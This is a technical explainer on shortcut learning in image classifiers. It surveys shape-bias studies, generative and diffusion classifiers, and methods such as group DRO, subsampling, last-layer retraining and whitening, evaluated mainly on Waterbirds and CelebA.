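CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it matches each image with a caption instead of a second copy of the image. With a caption such as "a cow in a field", the loss rewards the network for representing both the cow and the field. But grass in an image also helps the network match it to a caption that mentions only a cow. This is consistent with CLIP models being less accurate on animals in unusual settings.

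Pre-training a network to reconstruct images preserves more of each image in its features, but it doesn't prioritize the object over the background, such as a cow over the grass it stands on. A classifier later trained on those features can still use the grass to predict the label "cow".

### Scale and language supervision

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and noisy and blurred photographs. Eight models that had learned without labels behaved much like 24 ordinary supervised CNNs, except that three versions of SimCLR, a contrastive method, did better on noise, low contrast and images without coarse detail. Supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentation did just as well, so the improvement came from the augmentation,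 not the objective.

More training data had the largest effect. Standard networks with between 14 million and 940 million training images were much more accurate than those with ImageNet's 1.3 million, and some beat the human average, though people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. No model matched people's shape-bias score. Strong adversarial training raised the score but made the networks worse on most altered images.

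CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, made errors unusually similar to people's. To find out why, researchers used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than a standard ResNet-50, so better labels were probably not the reason. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did very poorly, so the objective was not enough either. The objective's effect depended on the architecture. Training sets collected from the web may also contain pictures that resemble the test images, which makes the benefit of scale harder to measure.

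Most of the other models made errors on the same images as each other, even when their architectures and objectives differed. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models with similar training data learn the same shortcuts. In support of this, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ImageNet made more similar errors than two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary images and the other on stylised ones.

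*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, a transformer trained on about four billion images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one version reached a shape-bias score of 87%, the highest recorded at the time. Most earlier models scored 20% to 30%. ViT-22B differed from those models in size, data and architecture, so it is unclear from the score which of these mattered. The 2023 result is also not a guide to current encoders.

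Scale did not weaken every association in the data. The same researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' features to predict whether a face was labeled "smiling" or "attractive". Larger models were more accurate for both men and women, but size alone did not change the gap in positive prediction rates between the two groups. A more accurate model reproduces the labels more closely, including any association they have with gender.

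### Turning a generator into a classifier

An ordinary, or *discriminative*, classifier estimates *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*. A *generative classifier* instead starts from a model that can produce images of a given class. That model estimates *p*(*x* | *y*), how likely the image is if the label is *y*. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x | k) p(k),

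where *p*(*y*) is how common the class is and the sum covers all classes. Suppose that an image is twice as likely under "cow" as under "camel". If the classes are equally common, the probability of "cow" is 2/3. If camels are three times as common, it is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

A diffusion model does not give *p*(*x* | *y*) directly, but its training task provides a substitute. The model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and the right label should make this easier because it indicates what lies under the noise. The procedure is:

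1. Draw random noise *ε* and a noise level *t*, and mix the noise with the image: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε. The number *ᾱ*ₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises.
2. Have the model predict the noise once for each label.
3. Measure the squared distance between each prediction and the true noise.
4. Repeat with more draws, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

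In symbols, apart from a constant and a choice of weights for the noise levels,

log p(x | y) ≈ −average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε‖²,

where *ε*_θ is the model's prediction. These illustrative errors are for one photograph of a cow:

| Noise level | Error with "cow" | Error with "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.310 | 0.306 |
| Medium | 0.140 | 0.152 |
| High | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Average | 0.170 | 0.173 |

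The classifier predicts "cow", although "camel" had the lower error at the low noise level. The noise level affects the error far more than the label does, so a fair comparison uses many noise draws and the same draws for every label.

This takes a lot of computation, because each draw requires one pass through a large network for every class. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), classifying one image took from 18 seconds for pet breeds to 1,000 seconds for ImageNet. Using a small CLIP model to narrow the ImageNet classes to 20 candidates first saved most of that time and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%. But if the small model follows a shortcut, it may discard the right class before the generator scores it.

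Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) report in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* that a diffusion classifier needed about 415 trillion operations per image on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, roughly 100,000 times as many as a ResNet-50. They replaced diffusion with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which predicts an image piece by piece from coarse to fine and gives the likelihood for a class in a single pass. An improved version of their VAR classifier needed 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,000 times more than the ResNet-50.

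### Scores on cue-conflict images

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers with the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti is autoregressive. The last column gives average accuracy on the 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021.

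| Model | Shape-bias score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

All three generators scored within or above the human range of 92% to 99%, but they were not the most accurate models and were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

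CLIP's two rows show that the choice of prompts can affect the comparison. With the single prompt that the generators used, CLIP's score was 23 points higher than with 80 prompts, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. Gavrikov and colleagues had found that prompts had almost no effect on a large CLIP model, so the size of this effect may depend on the exact model and wording.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise partly explained the generators' high scores, since it hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. Adding diffusion-style noise while training a ResNet-50 raised its score to 57%, and adding the noise at test time as well raised the score to 78%. Adding noise at test time also lowered accuracy by 14 points, so part of the higher score may come from hiding the texture. Imagen also classified images only 64 pixels wide, and that low resolution also removes fine detail.

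Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Stable Diffusion scored 93% on images 512 pixels wide, and Parti scored 92% without denoising. The generators also differed from the other models in training data and text encoders, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the generative objective.

### Results under distribution shift

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, made a better-controlled comparison of generative classifiers with three kinds of method that rebalance the data or emphasise difficult examples. They trained every model from scratch on the same data and chose settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, without using information about the shift. "Shifted" below means the worst group, a new hospital, or the worst region in later satellite images, depending on the data set.

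| Data set | Standard, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | Standard, shifted | Best alternative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
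| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best under all five shifts, although its lead on CelebA is negligible. Its gain on Waterbirds is the most impressive, but training from scratch probably explains much of the other models' low scores there. The standard network in Roder and Schweighofer's tests reached 74.9%. A team that can start from a pre-trained network may gain much less from a generative classifier than the table shows.

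The image generators were also larger, with 395 million weights against 26 million in a ResNet-50. Using a ResNet-152 did not help the standard classifier on Waterbirds, but that model is still far smaller than the generator. The text experiment is a cleaner control because both kinds of classifier could use the same architecture and number of weights. The generative classifier still did much better in the worst group (61.4% against 35.7%).

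Li and colleagues attribute the generator's advantage to the absence of gradient starvation. An ordinary classifier soon stops learning from a photograph of a cow on grass, but a generator still has to model the cow, because it can always raise the probability it assigns to the photograph. On the text data, the gradients on typical examples soon faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generator.

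Adding a generative task did not help by itself. A text model trained both to predict the text without being given its label and to predict the label had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, about the same as a model trained only to predict the label. The benefit came from modelling the text *given* the label and then classifying with Bayes' rule.

### When modelling the whole image does not help

A generative classifier can learn every cue and still rely on the shortcut. Li and colleagues studied this with *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), a simple generative classifier that represents each class by an average and a spread. In their synthetic data, the core input averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation *σ*. The shortcut is *B* or −*B*, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

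If there is unlimited data and the inputs vary independently within each class, LDA gives each input a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class:

- core: 2 / σ²
- shortcut: 1.6B / (0.36B²)

Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input gives the input's contribution to the output. The shortcut contributes 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, whatever the value of *B*, so making it larger, and thus more available, gives it no advantage. The core input contributes about 89 when *σ* = 0.15, far more than the shortcut, but only 5.6 when *σ* = 0.6, which is close to the shortcut's contribution. In the experiments, LDA ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when *σ* was 0.15, but did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data when *σ* was 0.6. Generative classifiers of this kind rely more on consistent cues, which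 helps only if the intended feature is the consistent one.

Diffusion classifiers can also depend heavily on backgrounds. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. When they changed the backgrounds of photographs from 20 classes, the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP. In scenes with several objects, large objects also misled it more easily.

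The way the error adds up over the image offers one explanation. In an illustrative photograph of a cow on sand, the cow covers 20% of the pixels. The label "cow" gives an error of 0.20 on the animal and 0.12 on the sand, while "camel" gives 0.26 and 0.10. The totals are

- cow: 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.136
- camel: 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.132

The classifier answers "camel", although "cow" fits the animal much better. Stable Diffusion learned from web images and captions, where "camel" may predict sand well. The results on Waterbirds may differ because that training set includes some birds on the wrong background, so the generator can learn that a bird's class does not determine its surroundings.

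Fathi and colleagues did find one shortcut that the diffusion classifier took less often than OpenCLIP. When a picture showed two fruits, OpenCLIP gave the named fruit the other one's colour 86.7% of the time, compared with 64% for the diffusion classifier. They report that the diffusion classifier also identified the right attribute more often in every other category they tested, but in their own results for materials it did so only 7.9% of the time, compared with 25.9% for OpenCLIP.

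The advantage did not carry over to Chen and colleagues' VAR classifier either:

| Model | ImageNet subset | Sketches | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Household objects in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 44.0% | 34.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 36.3% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 29.4% |
| Improved VAR classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 24.5% |

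Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising, not from the generative objective itself. The text classifier involves no denoising but still had strong results, which suggests that denoising doesn't explain robustness to every shift. Sketches remove texture and colour from the whole image, while a worst group reverses one association, so different properties of a model may help with each. Even the diffusion classifier beat the ResNet-50 on only one of these three shifts, and an ordinary transformer did almost as well on sketches.

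### Learning past the first easy cue

Spectral decoupling, the remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed for gradient starvation, keeps an ordinary classifier and changes only its loss. With label *y* = ±1 and output *f*, the loss for one image becomes

log(1 + exp(−y·f)) + (λ/2) f².

The second term penalises large outputs. Without it, training would keep pushing the output up. For a single image, the two terms balance where 1/(1 + exp(y·f)) = λ·y·f. With *λ* = 0.1, this happens at an output of about 1.63, or a probability of 84%.

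The grass is obvious in some photographs and faint in others, so a network that uses only grass will give outputs above 1.63 on some and below it on others. Learning the cow's outline can bring these outputs closer to 1.63. But if the grass gave exactly the same evidence in every image, all the outputs could equal 1.63 without the outline. The penalty therefore encourages the network to use several cues but does not guarantee that it will. It also cannot identify which cue is the intended one, and a team still has to choose *λ*.

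Another approach is *diversity training*, which trains several models on the same data and rewards them for disagreeing. Teney and colleagues and the method DivDis are well-known examples. There are two common ways to define disagreement:

- **By the pixels that matter.** A penalty applies when the outputs of two models are sensitive to the same changes in the input. If one model depends on the grass, the other has a reason to depend on something else.
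- **By the answers.** All the models have to fit the labelled images, but they get a reward for giving different answers on unlabelled ones. This needs unlabelled images in which the cues conflict, such as cows on sand. If every unlabelled cow also stands on grass, a model can disagree only by being wrong.

A second model may find another shortcut, such as the sky. Even if one of the models uses the cow's shape, someone still has to work out which one. Ordinary held-out accuracy cannot identify it and can lead to choosing the wrong model. On CivilComments, choosing by held-out accuracy would mean picking the standard classifier (90.6% against 79.8%), which had lower worst-group accuracy.

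A few labels can be enough to choose between two models if they are for images on which the models disagree. Suppose two models always disagree on cows on sand and camels on grass, and one is right on 90% of these images and the other on 10%. If a person labels five of these images, picked at random, the better model has about a 99% chance of being right on most of them. If the models disagree on only 5% of ordinary images, the team would need to run both models on about 100 images to find five disagreements, but would only have to label those five. Choosing among more models takes more labels, because there are more chances for a poor model to win by luck.

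### What fine-tuning can undo

Adapting a robust pre-trained network to a narrower task can reduce its robustness, a problem that Kumar and colleagues studied in 2022. This can happen even when no label is misleading. For example, suppose a very small network has one feature, *h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two signs of a cow, and its output is *v*·*h*. Pre-training has set all three weights to 1. In the new data, every cow has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and the output should be 2.

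If the team trains only the last weight, *v* becomes 2, and a cow that shows only the second sign also gets an output of 2. If the team trains all the weights in small steps, *v* and *w*₁ grow together until both are √2, or about 1.41. The familiar cow still gets 2, but the unfamiliar cow gets only 1.41, because *x*₂ was always zero in the new data and so *w*₂ did not change. Both versions fit the new data perfectly, so ordinary test accuracy would not show the difference.

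Training the last layer first and then the whole network can limit this problem, because less error remains to change the earlier layers, and none remains in the toy network. This will not help if the last layer learns a shortcut, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments with fixed features.

Chen and colleagues recently fine-tuned the VAR model by raising the likelihood of images under their correct labels and lowering it under wrong ones. With the other settings unchanged, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.7% on the ImageNet subset and from 77.1% to 81.2% on new photographs collected in a similar way, but fell from 40.4% to 36.0% on sketches. The sketch test had about 1,000 images, so chance could account for some of the fall, but accuracy on sketches also fell in a second comparison with different settings.

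Fine-tuning does not always remove a preference for shape, since ViT-22B scored 87% on shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Without a score from before fine-tuning, however, we can't tell whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that preference. A team adapting a model should therefore run the same shifted test on three versions: the original where possible, one with only a new last layer, and the fully fine-tuned network.

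## Training against a known shortcut

A team that knows the shortcut can label which images contain it, then use those labels to train the model or to choose between models. The methods below differ mainly in how many labels they need.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, the data set on which researchers most often test these methods. They combined photographs of birds with land or water scenes from another collection and put most of the birds on the background that suits them. A *group* is the set of images that share one combination of label and background. The 4,795 training images divide as follows:

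| | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95.0%, but it is wrong on all 240 images in the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. A model that uses the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group has a lower average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 90%.

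### Group labels for every training image

The simplest use of group labels is to balance the groups so that the background no longer predicts the label. *Subsampling* discards images until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images in Waterbirds. *Reweighting* keeps all the images but samples each group equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

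In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with more complicated methods. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The image models were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last two columns cover Waterbirds, CelebA and two text data sets.

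| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four data sets | Change in average without group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | −15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% | −19.7 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% | −13.1 |
| Subsampled classes | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 69.6% | −24.4 |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | −17.2 |
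| Subsampled groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | −14.9 |

The best result on Waterbirds came from subsampling the training set to 224 images, less than 5% of the original. However, most of the differences between the methods that use group labels are no larger than the variation between runs. Subsampling is also by far the fastest, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

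Balancing the classes needs no group labels, but it doesn't weaken the shortcut on Waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images in each class, so it still matches in 95% of the images after balancing. Class balancing is more useful on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class.

Subsampling preserves worst-group accuracy better than reweighting in long training. A large network can memorise the exceptions, and giving them more weight doesn't stop this. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties on the network's weights and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 points with subsampling.

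#### Minimising the largest group loss

Balancing fixes the weight of each group in advance. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, changes the weights during training to minimise

max_g L_g,

where *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*. Each step works like this:

1. Draw an image from one of the groups and calculate its loss *ℓ*.
2. Multiply the group's weight *q*_g by exp(*ηℓ*), where *η* is a small step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
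3. Update the network with the image's gradient multiplied by *q*_g.

With *η* = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. After ten such steps for each group, the high-loss group's weight has grown nearly sevenfold relative to the low-loss group's.

The method has little to work with once the network fits every training image, because then every group's loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images:

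| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. A network under such a penalty has to get some training images wrong. With standard training, these errors fall on the small groups because they barely affect the average loss, so regularisation on its own makes the shortcut problem worse. Group DRO prevents this because a group with many errors soon has the largest loss, which is the loss that group DRO minimises.

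Models also generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of images in the group. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest, landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

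#### Penalising the background in the features

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty on the features to the worst-group loss. Their method, SCER, averages the features of each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a *spurious direction*, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a *core direction*. If *β* is the classifier's weights and Σ is the covariance of the features, the penalty for a direction Δ is in effect

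β·Δ / √(βᵀΣβ),

which is how far a change in that direction moves the output, measured in standard deviations of the output. Training lowers this quantity for the spurious direction (*s*) and raises it for the core direction (*c*). Under the paper's assumptions, the worst-group error is typically Φ(*s*/2 − *c*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration, with *c* = 3, reducing *s* from 1 to 0 would cut the error from 16% to 7%.

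SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, against 78.6% for group DRO. But the 78.6% comes from an earlier comparison by other researchers, and Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% from group DRO after tuning. The comparison therefore does not establish that SCER's penalty on the features adds 12.6 points. On CelebA, SCER tied with another recent method at 91.4%.

### Group labels for a small set

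Labelling the background of every image is often too expensive. *Last-layer retraining* needs group labels only for a held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022):

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Subsample the held-out images so that all groups are the same size, and train a new last layer on them.

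The last layer only computes weighted sums of the features it receives. If a new last layer classifies birds well on both backgrounds, the frozen network must already have encoded the bird, and the old last layer gave too much weight to the background. In the worked example with cows and camels, balancing the ground would leave the outline's final contribution at 2.94 but reduce the ground's from 2.20 to ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.

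Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network did not encode, and Hermann and Lampinen's experiments showed that training can weaken a feature even when it predicts the label perfectly. A team can check whether the feature is missing by measuring accuracy on balanced images that were not used in retraining. Accuracy on the retraining images cannot show this, because a ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, enough to fit 224 images whatever they show. If accuracy on the new images stays low even after retraining on a larger balanced set, the feature is probably missing, and the team has to fine-tune the earlier layers or change the training images.

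The method also fails when the held-out set contains no exceptions to the shortcut, even if the network has encoded the bird. This is probably part of why it failed when Roder and Schweighofer removed the birds on the "wrong" background.

#### Why last-layer retraining works

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved robustness, even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which a network's features for training images of each class shrink towards a single point, but its features for new images do not. If so, retraining on new images might produce a fairer boundary between classes. However, the features had not collapsed after the usual amount of training, or even after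 more than three times as much.

The researchers then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The retrained model's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same balance, and the two had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds.

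Groups can become better balanced without anyone noticing. In the earlier work on Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which has more balanced groups than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, uses its loss to balance the groups. It weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−*γp*), where *p* is the first model's probability for the correct label, and also adjusts for class size. With *γ* = 4, an image with *p* = 0.10 counts about 30 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. Images with a misleading background tend to have a low *p*, so the method gives them more weight without using group labels.

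Hill and colleagues found a few combinations of class-balancing methods in which retraining beat every fully trained network by more than one standard deviation. Their main result is still useful to a team with a small budget for labels, because balancing a small held-out set achieves much of what balancing the whole training set would.

#### Using the first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses group labels only to choose its settings. The procedure is:

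1. Train a standard model for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the full data, with each of those images repeated *λ* times.

If the first model relied only on the background, its mistakes in Waterbirds would be the 240 minority images. With *λ* = 20, they would become 4,800 of 9,355 images, and the background would match the bird in 49% of the data. With *λ* = 100, it would match in only 16%, and the model could learn the reverse shortcut. The length of the first stage also matters, because a model trained for too long makes no mistakes on the training images, and one stopped too early makes many that are unrelated to the background.

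These settings may explain why the method only matched standard training on Waterbirds and did worse on CelebA in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. The method's five CelebA runs had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

### No group labels

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) changes the features before fitting the probe and uses no group labels.

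Unlike the two-weight model in the worked example, a probe with thousands of features can fit the exceptions with incidental details, and the usual penalty on large weights then helps to decide which features it uses. Divide the features into uncorrelated directions, and let *v*_k be the weight on direction *k* after scaling that direction to unit variance. If *λ*_k is the direction's original variance, the penalty is

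Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

The ground input in the worked example was ±5 and the outline ±1, so their variances were 25 and 1. The ground therefore needs a squared weight only 1/25 as large as the outline's to have the same effect on the output. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling every direction to a variance of 1. Rescaling the original features one by one is not enough, because they are correlated. A further correction keeps whitening from greatly inflating directions that are almost entirely noise.

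Whitening does not remove the shortcut's correlation with the label, so its success depends on the intended feature being the better predictor. Holstege and colleagues analyse synthetic data in which a core feature averages ±1 according to the label, and a shortcut averages ±*γ*. Both have the same relative noise *σ*. With a very large number of examples, and even more noise features, the ratio of their contributions to the whitened probe's output is

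core / shortcut = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρσ²).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the shortcut and the label. *γ* no longer appears, so a larger shortcut has no advantage. If the shortcut matches the label in 90% of examples, *ρ* is 0.8. The core feature then contributes 46 times as much as the shortcut when *σ* = 0.1, but only 2.5 times as much when *σ* = 0.6.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over individually rescaled features. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation is not a high-variance feature, so removing the preference for such features does not weaken the shortcut. Whitening could do harm where the intended feature, rather than the shortcut, has high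 variance.

Choosing a varied subset of images is less promising. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund et al., 2026) selected images that cover rare visual concepts, such as unusual backgrounds. On Waterbirds, its method beat ten others at four of five subset sizes, but never exceeded the 80.1% worst-group accuracy of training on all the images. Selecting for rare concepts apparently helps much less than knowing which images break the correlation.

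### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models can classify birds without any training on Waterbirds, so rebalancing the training set is not an option unless a team trains something on top. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, found that a large CLIP model places landbirds on water closer on average to the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" than it places waterbirds on land. Their correction leaves the model unchanged:

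1. Collect an equal number of reference images for each group.
2. Measure the similarity *s* between a new image and a prompt for each group, such as "waterbird with land background".
3. Compare the image's distance to its nearest reference images in that group with the usual distances among them. The ratio *D* is about 1 if the image fits the group, and larger if it is an outlier.
4. Replace *s* with *s*/*D*^λ, where *λ* sets the strength of the correction, and choose the class with the highest score. An average of each class's scores also competes.

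Suppose that a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.25 to the prompt for waterbirds on land. If *D* is 1.4 for the first group and 1.0 for the second, the scores with *λ* = 1 become 0.19 and 0.25, and the prediction changes from landbird to waterbird. The researchers report gains in worst-group and average accuracy across several benchmarks. The method is "zero-shot" in the sense that it changes no weights, but it still needs images from every group. A variant uses CLIP to predict each reference image's background, which reduces labelling but introduces CLIP's errors.

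In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) retrain the image encoder instead. They observe that models such as SigLIP 2 and CLIP represent a scene as roughly the sum of an object and a background. On a scale where 1 means an exact sum, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. Pasting one bird onto many random backgrounds and averaging the encoder's outputs therefore leaves the bird plus an average background that carries no information about the class. They then train the encoder to output this average, called the bird's *anchor*, for the same bird on every new background.

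A linear probe on the retrained encoder reached a worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on its usual background. Without retraining or a probe, CLIP scored 51.3% and SigLIP 2 50.9%. Zaazou and Thomas believe this is the first result above 90% in this setting, although Roder and Schweighofer reported 92.2% for background swapping in the same year. The method has an advantage on this test because its pasted training pictures came from the same bird and scene collections as Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas also tested real photographs and found that about 50 cut-out objects were enough for nearly the full benefit.

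The anchors were essential. When the encoder was trained towards one arbitrary point per class instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on pasted pictures but as low as 11.7% on real ones.

### How reported gains can mislead

A method that uses no group labels in training may still use them to choose the settings and the stopping point. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, standard training would have averaged 57.9% instead of 73.5% if these choices had been made without group labels. Group DRO would have averaged 65.6%, less than standard training with a group-labelled validation set. Readers can recognise this problem by checking which accuracy the researchers used to pick the final model.

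The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues found that, after tuning, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%, a gain of 27.7 points. Idrissi and colleagues found a gain of only 1.6 points, mostly because their standard network already reached 85.5%. Starting from a better network can also raise the baseline and shrink the gain, as the low scores of networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds suggest. Most of the results above come from ResNet-50, so a team with a newer network should first measure how much of the problem remains. Newer networks don't always do better, since CLIP and SigLIP 2 have nearly equal scores.

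Wrong labels do the most damage in small groups. CelebA has 66,874 men labelled as not blond and 1,387 labelled as blond. If 1% of the men without blond hair were mislabelled as blond, they would account for about 670 of the "blond men", nearly half of that group. Any method that gives more weight to small groups or to examples the model often gets wrong would then give more weight to the labelling errors. Waterbirds also contains wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so a one-point lead among the highest scores means little. Wrong labels are a likely cause of the remaining errors in the worst group if the model's predictions there look correct to a person.

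Balancing the background does not stop a model from learning a second, unlisted shortcut, and worst-group accuracy over the listed groups will not reveal it. Suppose a watermark also matches the label in 95% of images, whatever the background. Only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would then have a misleading watermark, so a model could ignore the background, rely on the watermark and still have a high worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can tolerate imperfectly specified groups, but this does not protect against a cue unrelated to those groups. The Whac-A-Mole tests with two cues are a better check for a second shortcut.

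Average accuracy usually falls, because the shortcut did help on ordinary images. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, it fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both models and the other groups keep their relative sizes, group DRO is more accurate overall once waterbirds on land make up more than about 12% of images, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Average accuracies from different papers are hard to compare, because some papers weight the groups by their share of the training set and others use a more balanced test set.

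### Choosing by the labels available

If all the training images have group labels, subsampling the groups is a good first step. It is fast, has few settings to tune and provides a baseline for judging other methods. If the smallest group is so small that subsampling discards too much data, group DRO with strong regularisation and early stopping is worth trying.

When only a small set of images has group labels, practitioners can use part of it to choose settings and retrain the last layer on a balanced version of the rest. If accuracy on fresh balanced images is too low, they can also train a model on the small set to predict the missing group labels, then use group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes this approach under the name Spread Spurious Attribute.

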